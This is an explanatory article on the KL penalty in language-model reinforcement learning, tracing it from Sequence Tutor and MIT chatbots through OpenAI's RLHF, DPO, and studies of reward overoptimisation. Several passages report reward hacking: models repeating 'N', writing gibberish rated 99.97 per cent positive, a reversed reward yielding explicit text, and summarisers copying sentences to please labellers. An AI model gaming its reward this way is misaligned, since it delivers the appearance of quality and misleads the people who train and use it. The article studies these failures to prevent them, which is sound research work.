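For the melodies, the network learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but 63 per cent of the notes it produced were in passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers used a composition textbook to write rewards for things such as staying in key, repeating short motifs and avoiding too many repeated notes. They compared three learning methods, including Ψ-learning and the method that the chatbot papers later called KL-control Q.

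After training, almost no notes were in excessively repetitive passages. The Q-learning version raised the share of notes in a motif from 6 to 76 per cent. Some qualities got slightly worse. For example, the share of notes outside the key rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and fewer melodies had a single highest note.

The researchers also trained a network on the rewards alone, without the prior. The frozen network gave the notes that the reward-only network chose an average probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38. There were 38 possible actions, so those choices looked essentially random compared with the original songs.

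In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies from all three KL-control methods to those from the original network. When people compared the chatbots with their prior, however, they preferred the prior. The original melody network had an obvious fault that a simple rule could measure, and fixing it made the music more pleasant. The chatbots' rewards were a much less accurate measure of a good conversation.

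The molecule experiment had a problem more like the chatbots' pleasantries. The network wrote molecules as strings of characters and was rewarded for valid strings and for properties useful in drugs. At first, it exploited the rewards by repeating "N" or writing long chains of carbon atoms. After the researchers added penalties for these strings, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent, but an overall score for resemblance to known drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

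The trained network still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Jaques and colleagues explain that such molecules are more likely to be valid and score well on some of the rewards, and that carbon is already very likely under the prior. The KL penalty therefore did little to discourage carbon, as was later the case with the phrase "have a great day".

*Sequence Tutor* also helps clarify two settings in the chatbot papers. It reports that raising c made the melodies more probable under the frozen network, so in that work, at least, a larger c meant a stronger penalty, as the equations imply. It also used a discount of 0.5 for melodies and 0.95 for molecules. The chatbots' unexplained discount of 0.5 may have come from the melody experiments.

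The chatbot preprint, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same objective to logged conversations. Its main contribution to the history of the penalty was using KL-control to improve learning from a fixed log, which the MIT group claims it was the first to do.

### The same objective at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a particular style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They give each piece of text y, written in response to a prompt x, the reward

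R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the score for the text, π is the policy and ρ is the prior. On average, the logarithm is the KL divergence, so training maximises

E[r] − β × KL(policy‖prior).

The chatbot objective was E[r]/c − KL(policy‖prior). Multiplying it by c gives the objective used by Ziegler and colleagues, with c in place of β. They also give the same best policy, proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), where ρ is the prior.

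The way they trained the model was very different, as the table shows. The left column describes the 2020 chatbots based on plain VHRED.

| | MIT chatbots | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Formulas for laughter, sentiment, questions and so on | Model trained on people's choices between texts |
| Text used to train the policy | Logged replies from other chatbots | New text from the policy itself |
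| Learning method | Q-learning and Ψ-learning | Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) |
| Discount | 0.5 | 1, meaning no discount |
| Penalty strength | c fixed at 2 | β fixed, or adjusted during training |
| Parameters | 76.6 million | 774 million |

PPO changes the policy's probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them. The model writes a text, receives a score for it, and becomes more or less likely to write similar texts. As in online learning, this avoids the extrapolation errors that made Batch Q incoherent, but it creates a new problem if the score is wrong.

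To obtain the scores, OpenAI showed people four possible texts and asked them to choose the best. The researchers then trained a reward model so that the probability of choosing text i was

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

If two texts have scores of 1 and 0, for example, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first. In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated texts from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards shifted as the model changed. Ziegler and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues for the method of learning from comparisons. Christiano also co-wrote the OpenAI paper. The two main parts of this early RLHF system therefore came from different lines of research.

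The team rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the prior's texts had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes β easier to interpret than c was for the chatbots. For news summaries, β was 0.1, so a gain of one standard deviation in the score offset 10 nats of divergence over the whole summary. If one summary scores one standard deviation higher than another, its odds against the other are about 22,000 times higher under the best policy than under the prior. This penalty is fairly weak, and it was even weaker for Reddit posts, where β was 0.03.

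### Three reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for including the KL term. It encourages variety, because it contains the policy's entropy. It keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, where labellers were asked to judge only style, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic.

The chatbot group had similar reasons, except that its Q-network was what could misjudge unfamiliar text. At OpenAI, it was the reward model.

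Collecting new judgements during training can also reduce this problem. OpenAI tried retraining the reward model on people's choices between texts from the changing policy, and also tried a simpler version that used only choices between the original model's texts. The paper calls the simpler version "offline" because of how the judgements were collected, but the policy still wrote new text throughout training, unlike the MIT chatbots. New judgements made little difference in the style tasks, but labellers preferred the summaries trained with them in about two-thirds of comparisons.

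### Holding the divergence at a target

OpenAI found that two training runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the prior. This made the results hard to compare, so for some experiments the team chose a target divergence and let a program adjust β. The program first calculates an error

e = (KL − target) / target

and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e.

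The target for positive sentiment was 10 nats. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the current divergence is 14 nats. The error is 0.4, which the program limits to 0.2, so β rises to

0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.102.

If the divergence later falls to 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and the program lowers β by 1 per cent. Each update can change β by at most 2 per cent, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. If the program adjusts β once per batch, it makes nearly 2,000 adjustments in a full training run on one of the style tasks.

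A target of 10 nats still leaves the policy a lot of room to move away from the prior. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the target allows about 0.42 nats per token on average, slightly more than the divergence from shifting two equally likely words to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy could also reach 10 nats by writing only the most cheerful 1 in 22,000 of the prior's continuations.

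With this controller, the MIT group could have trained every bot in the chatbot study to the same divergence, which would have made differences in ratings better evidence about the rewards.

### What the model wrote without the penalty

To test the penalty under controlled conditions, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judgements with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without the penalty, the model continued different passages from novels with the same string of words, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this text as 99.97 per cent likely to be positive.

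The team also tried rewarding entropy without penalising distance from the prior. The text became slightly more varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly", but it was still gibberish and scored just as highly. An entropy bonus rewards variety even when the text is nonsense, so the ln p term was needed to keep the language natural.

The penalty let the researchers control how far a policy diverged from the prior. As they allowed more divergence, the sentiment score kept rising and the text became less natural. They also estimated the best possible score at each level of divergence by drawing many samples from the prior and weighting the positive ones more heavily. After two million samples, the trained policies scored well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

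A programming error showed by accident that a KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent while the wrong reward trains it to produce what people don't want. The error reversed the reward, but training still favoured natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

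### Results with human judgements

For positive sentiment, labellers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons, after the model had been trained on only 5,000 human choices. The chatbots did much less well against their prior, but the tasks were different. OpenAI asked people to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, which was the quality that training had increased, while the MIT group asked people how good the whole conversation was.

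The samples show the same drift toward cheerfulness, which was intended here. In one passage, three frightened people approach a police officer. In all three printed continuations from the trained model, he smiles at them.

Ziegler and colleagues also compared the model trained on human choices with one trained on the Amazon sentiment classifier. Labellers preferred the first model 77 per cent of the time. The classifier was probably at a disadvantage because it had learned from product reviews, while the prompts came from novels. Still, the result supports the team's decision to learn a reward from people instead of using a ready-made measure of sentiment.

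Human choices could also be a poor measure of quality. After training on 60,000 choices, the summarising model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. People from the same labelling company also evaluated the finished models, so the evaluation could have the same flaw.

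### What RLHF took from the chatbots

The citation in the OpenAI paper shows that Jaques's work influenced an early RLHF system. Her work passed on the practice of penalising a language model for moving away from a fixed pretrained copy. The form of the penalty and the optimal policy under it go back to Todorov and Kappen. The chatbot preprint gave OpenAI an example of the penalty in dialogue, but *Sequence Tutor* by itself contained everything needed to write the objective.

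Most of what was specific to the chatbot method did not pass into OpenAI's system. PPO doesn't take a maximum over the estimated values of untried words, so it doesn't need pessimistic Q-values. OpenAI turned off dropout during training, which the MIT group had used to get its five estimates. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to work on tasks where programmed rewards are poor substitutes for what people want, so counts of "haha" or question marks didn't suit their purpose.

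Like the MIT group, Meta later trained on user reactions, in this case heart emojis, but it used a learned reward model like OpenAI's instead of formulas.

### From PPO to direct preference optimisation

OpenAI kept the penalty in its larger 2020 summarisation project and in InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. In both, the prior was a model already fine-tuned on human-written examples of the task, which made it a better model for the penalty to hold the policy near.

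Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the best policy to avoid training a separate reward model. If the best policy is proportional to p × exp(r/β), then the difference in reward between two replies must be

r₁ − r₂ = β × ( ln(π₁/p₁) − ln(π₂/p₂) )

where π₁ and p₁ are the probabilities that the policy and the prior give to the first reply, and π₂ and p₂ are those for the second. The constant Z cancels because it is the same for both replies. DPO puts this difference into the formula for people's choices and adjusts the policy until it predicts those choices well.

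If the prior gives two replies the same probability and people prefer the first 75 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. With β at 0.1, the policy has to make the first reply 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as the second. With β at 1, the first reply has to be only three times as likely. β still sets the strength of the KL penalty, although the training program never subtracts a penalty from a reward.

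DPO can also return to learning from a fixed set of replies, as in the chatbot experiment. It doesn't have the same problem with Q-values, since it never estimates the value of every possible next word. But it still has little evidence about replies unlike those in its data.

### Why reasoning training may need less of it

Developers still use the KL penalty in RLHF. Meta's 2025 work on heart emojis included it, and Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, describe it as a typical part of reinforcement learning for language models. They credit Ziegler and colleagues for it, without mentioning the chatbot papers.

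Use of the KL penalty varies more when models are trained to solve mathematical or programming problems, and some methods use a weak penalty or none. A program can often check the final answer, so there is no learned reward model that might misjudge unfamiliar text. A model may also have to move far from its prior to learn a new way of solving a problem. Leaving out the penalty also saves computation, because the developer doesn't have to run the prior alongside the policy. Companies seldom publish the settings for their largest models, so it is hard to know how common each choice is in 2026.

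Despite their paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues keep the penalty but weaken it where the prior is uncertain. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The model usually failed at a few points in its working, where it treated the longer number as if it had only seven digits. It was less certain at these "critical tokens" than elsewhere, and a mistake there almost always led to a wrong answer. An ordinary KL penalty keeps the model close to the prior at these tokens too, although the model has to depart from the prior there.

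Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiply each token's penalty by a power of the prior's certainty, which runs from 0 to 1. An exponent of 10 (chosen here for illustration) would cut the penalty to about a quarter at a critical token where certainty is 0.87, but would leave most of it in place for ordinary tokens, where certainty is close to 1.

With this change, the model learned eight-digit addition significantly better than with the ordinary penalty. It also kept a high probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens, while the model trained with the ordinary penalty often slipped back toward its original probabilities. The method would help less where the prior is confidently wrong, because the penalty would remain strong there. The experiment compared two forms of the penalty on a simple task with a very small model, so it is not evidence for removing the penalty when training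 large models.

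## What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep a chatbot's language fluent, its replies within the range where the reward is accurate, and its behaviour good. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The MIT chatbots, for example, mostly wrote plausible English but filled their conversations with pleasantries.

### Fluency and the Bayesian reading

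*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that training on reward alone would ruin a language model even if the reward were perfect. The policy with the highest average reward always writes the highest-scoring reply. If one answer to "what's up?" scores 5.01 and a hundred others score 5, that policy never gives any of the hundred. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite reports of it in translation, summarisation, story writing, code generation and the MIT chatbots.

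The best policy under a KL penalty is the pretrained model's distribution times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The pretrained model is the prior belief about what to write, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and the best policy is the revised belief, or posterior.

Suppose that the prior jokes in 20 per cent of its replies, that jokes earn 2 more units of reward than other replies, and that β is 2. The odds of a joke then rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^(2/2), or about 0.68, which is a probability of about 40 per cent. A Bayesian who started with a 20 per cent probability that a joke was the right reply would reach the same figure after seeing evidence 2.7 times as likely if a joke was right as if it was not.

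The penalty preserves variety because replies with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as before training, so the model can still give all hundred answers that score 5. Korbak and colleagues make this argument without experiments, but OpenAI's sentiment test supports it, since the model wrote gibberish without the penalty. The MIT results are weaker evidence because the 2020 KL-control bots also lost some fluency.

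The penalty restricts gibberish less as the policy moves further from the prior. If the prior writes gibberish in one reply per million, a policy 0.28 nats away can write it in at most 3 per cent of replies. At 10 nats, the target OpenAI used for sentiment, it can do so in up to 76 per cent. At that distance, the text stays readable only if the reward doesn't strongly favour gibberish.

On the Bayesian reading, the posterior can be only as good as the prior and the reward together. The policy keeps the prior's faults unless the reward penalizes them, and it picks up the reward's faults wherever the prior gives the affected replies enough probability. The formula also uses the same β for every reply, so it gives the reward's poor estimates as much weight as its good ones, whereas a careful reasoner would give unreliable evidence less weight.

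### How far a policy can move before quality falls

The usual reason for a KL penalty in RLHF is that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from familiar text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

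The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The formula fails very close to the start, but elsewhere it fits well.

The curve has the same shape around its peak whatever the constants. A policy trained to a quarter of the best divergence gets 85 per cent of the possible gain. At four times the best divergence it keeps 61 per cent, and at 7.4 times it keeps none. A developer who has to guess where to stop therefore loses less by stopping too early than too late.

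Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the fall in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the proxy score at any given divergence improved but the gold score did not, so the gap between them widened. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and PPO already limits the size of each update.

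The number of nats that is safe also depends on the training method. Picking the highest-scoring of n independent replies gives a divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats for the four candidates on Chai and 2.0 for the 20 in the BlenderBot experiment. These systems had a limit on divergence without any explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this method both improves and overoptimises at much smaller divergences than reinforcement learning does, so a limit that works for one may be far too loose for the other.

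*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. It reports that the same formula fits its results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Neither study used people to measure quality, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture any difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. That difference may be the main problem with rewards such as laughter.

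### One reply in a million

A small divergence does not always mean a small effect on the reward. Suppose that the prior writes a certain worthless reply once in a million times, that the reward wrongly scores it at 1,000, and that other replies average 0. Training moves 1 per cent of the policy's probability onto this reply. The average reward rises by about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while the divergence is

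0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

With a strength of 2, the KL penalty for this is 0.16 units of reward. On graphs of reward and KL divergence, the model would appear to have improved hugely while barely changing, although 99 per cent of its replies were no better than before and the other 1 per cent were worthless.

The error in a reward is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, a policy can go further into the tail and raise its reward without limit while its divergence from the prior shrinks toward zero and its real quality stays the same as the prior's. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². A score of 1,000 then has a prior probability of one in a million, as above, and a score of a million has a prior probability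 of one in a trillion. Writing the million-point reply once in 100,000 times also raises the average reward by 10, but adds only 0.00015 nats of divergence.

If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the one-in-a-million error is only about 4.8, and moving 1 per cent of the probability onto it raises the average score by only 0.05. Making all the better-scoring replies slightly more common would raise it by about 0.4 for the same 0.08 nats, so training is unlikely to concentrate on freak replies.

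Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and generated texts with two open reward models to check for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with inflated scores. Using the best one for 1 per cent of replies would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases, but there is no sign that this failure is common in current reward models.

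A developer can also prevent it by capping the reward. The MIT group's question reward could not exceed 1, while a raw count of "ha" has no fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a cap does harm where extreme values are real, as in share trading, but it is hard to imagine a chatbot reply a thousand times better than a good one.

### Chi-squared as a stricter penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure for offline training, because it doesn't track how much less accurate a reward model becomes as the policy changes. They propose the chi-squared divergence,

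χ² = ½ × Σ p(x) × (π(x)/p(x) − 1)²

where p is the prior and π the policy. The ratio π/p enters as a square instead of a logarithm, so a large increase in a rare reply costs far more.

The million-to-one example shows the advantage. On the prior's own replies, the reward's root-mean-square error is 1, because one reply in a million is wrong by 1,000. On the new policy's replies, the average error is 10. By a standard inequality, this average can be at most √(1 + 2χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the prior's replies. Here χ² is 50, so the limit is 10.05, very close to the actual error. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, which doesn't indicate such a large increase.

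The table compares the best policies under the two penalties, each set to a strength of 2. It uses the pleasantry from the earlier calculation, which has a prior probability of 5 per cent and a reward advantage of 4.

| Penalty | Share of pleasantries | Share of the rare reply scored at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior) | 5% | 0.0001% |
| KL | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| Chi-squared | 15% | 0.05% |

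A chi-squared penalty almost eliminates the rare reply but only halves the share of pleasantries, and a stronger KL penalty could also have halved that share. The chi-squared penalty protects against overrated replies for which there is little data, but the MIT log contained plenty of data on pleasantries.

Huang and colleagues put the idea into practice by changing one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/p) with π/p + ln(π/p). The resulting method, χPO, combines both penalties. They prove that with enough data it does about as well as any policy whose replies the data cover adequately. The proof assumes that the compared replies came from the prior, that people's choices follow the usual formula for preferences, that rewards are bounded, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the best policy.

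"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" also tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with a model of about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether each summary beat a baseline.

| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

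At its best setting, DPO did about as well as χPO. The large differences appeared when the penalty was weak or training went on too long. Part of this is expected, because the same β keeps χPO closer to the prior. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, which matters to a developer who can't test many of them. It doesn't show that χPO produces better summaries than carefully tuned DPO.

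### What the newer guarantees assume

Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 seem more favourable to KL penalties. They prove how many logged examples are enough to learn a policy within ε of the best one. Without a penalty, the number usually grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as much data. With a KL penalty, it can grow as 1/ε, so halving ε takes only twice as much.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this for single decisions, such as choosing one whole reply. The log has to cover the replies that the best policy would give, but it need not cover those of every other policy. The proof assumes that the prior produced the log and that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions. The method also lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce, which theorists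 call *pessimism*. Without pessimism, comparable guarantees require either a log that covers every policy or an amount of data that can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026).

Leaving out pessimism does more harm over a series of decisions. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies a method close to Ψ-learning. Without pessimism, its guarantee includes the factor exp(H(H + 1)/c), where H is the number of decisions and c is the penalty strength. For an eleven-token reply at c = 2, this is e⁶⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸. Adding pessimism removes the factor. Combining a KL penalty with the lowest of five estimates, as the MIT group did, was therefore sensible in principle, although a minimum over dropout passes is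 a much cruder form of pessimism than the one in the proofs.

Hao and colleagues also let the log come from a policy other than the prior, as it did at MIT. They point out that the penalty then no longer keeps the new policy close to the log, so they have to assume separately that the log covers what the best policy does. Because a language model gives every token some probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too. To meet the assumption, the log would have to contain all 20,000 tokens in every state the best policy reaches, and the neural.chat log fell far short of this.

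When the prior did produce the log, a developer may not need such an assumption. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves a guarantee of this sort for a pessimistic method, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength is at least 1.4/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. The chatbots' discount of 0.5 gives a threshold of 2.8, somewhat above their penalty strength of 2. Liu also shows that with weaker penalties, a method without pessimism can fail badly when many of the possible actions are rare in the log.

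These results are compatible with the case for chi-squared because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues compare policies by reward alone. The newer papers subtract the KL penalty from the reward before comparing, so when the penalty is strong, the policy to match is close to the prior and easier to learn. Two of them also count every state separately, which is impossible for conversations. All of them assume that the logged reward is correct apart from random noise. If the reward is laughter, the proof guarantees a policy that is nearly the best at getting laughs under the penalty, whether or not people like talking to it.

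### Why good behaviour is the hardest to protect

A small KL divergence from the prior somewhat limits the damage. If the quality of a reply lies between 0 and 1, a policy's average quality can differ from the prior's by at most √(KL/2). Meta's chatbot could have nearly quadrupled its use of "bye" with a divergence of 0.02 nats, which can lower average quality by at most 0.1. For the pleasantry example, at 0.28 nats, the limit is 0.37. Above 2 nats the formula gives more than 1, so it no longer limits the drop. The bound is also relative to the prior, so if the prior behaves badly, a policy close to it can too.

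Within that limit, the penalty doesn't distinguish better replies from worse ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty leads to ever better replies. They suspect that error and quality are related in practice, and suggest this is why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails.

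In one example of how this can happen, reply quality follows a bell curve, and the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad replies. For middling replies it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. A very high score could come from a superb reply or an overrated middling one, but middling replies are so much more common that they get nearly all the top scores. Strong training on this reward therefore makes the policy produce mostly mediocre replies, a description that fits pleasantries well.

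Strengthening the penalty does not correct such a reward. Suppose a pleasantry earns 4 units more than an average reply and a helpful answer earns 2 more. At c = 2, training multiplies the odds of the pleasantry by 7.4 and those of the helpful answer by 2.7. At c = 4, the factors are 2.7 and 1.6. The pleasantry gains more at every setting because the penalty scales down all the reward differences without changing their order, so only a different reward can make the helpful answer gain more.

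### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Even so, a badly chosen penalty strength can keep a good reward from improving the bot. The MIT papers don't report testing different values of c, so nobody knows whether a stronger penalty would have brought their bots' ratings back up to the prior's or higher, though a developer could test this.

1. Train one policy at each of several strengths, such as 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, with the reward and everything else unchanged. Include the untrained prior in the comparison, since it is what an infinitely strong penalty would give.

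2. Measure the divergence each policy actually reaches, since it can differ between runs at the same strength, or use a controller like OpenAI's and vary its target instead.

3. Have new people rate whole conversations with each bot and with the prior, without knowing which is which. The raters should not be those whose votes or reactions supplied the reward.

4. Plot the ratings against the square root of the divergence. If they rise and then fall, choose a policy at or a little before the peak, and test it against the prior again with a fresh group of people, in case it came out best by luck.

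Collecting the ratings would be the main expense. If they varied as much as in the MIT study, about 75 conversations per bot would give a margin of error of 2 points on the difference between two bots' total scores (out of 35). A 1-point margin would take about 300 conversations per bot.

Training one policy with a weak penalty and rating copies saved at different stages may reduce the training needed. This relies on the penalty acting like early stopping, which Gao and colleagues found for PPO with a gold model as the judge. The approach is less safe for offline Q-learning, where the penalty also changes the value estimates and can determine whether the bot learns to write sentences at all. In either case, training should stop when human ratings level off, even if the reward is still rising.

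If no penalty strength produces a policy better than the prior, the developer should look at the replies whose frequency rose most and those with the highest rewards. If these replies are strange but score extremely high, the developer should cap the reward, use pessimistic estimates or use a chi-squared penalty. If they are ordinary but people find them dull, the developer should change the reward or collect new human judgements of what the trained policy writes. If the prior often gives the same poor replies, it is better to fine-tune it on good conversations before any reinforcement learning. This also makes the penalty more useful, because it then keeps the policy close to a better model. If the only complaint is a fault that software can recognise, such as swearing, a filter can reject those replies without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.
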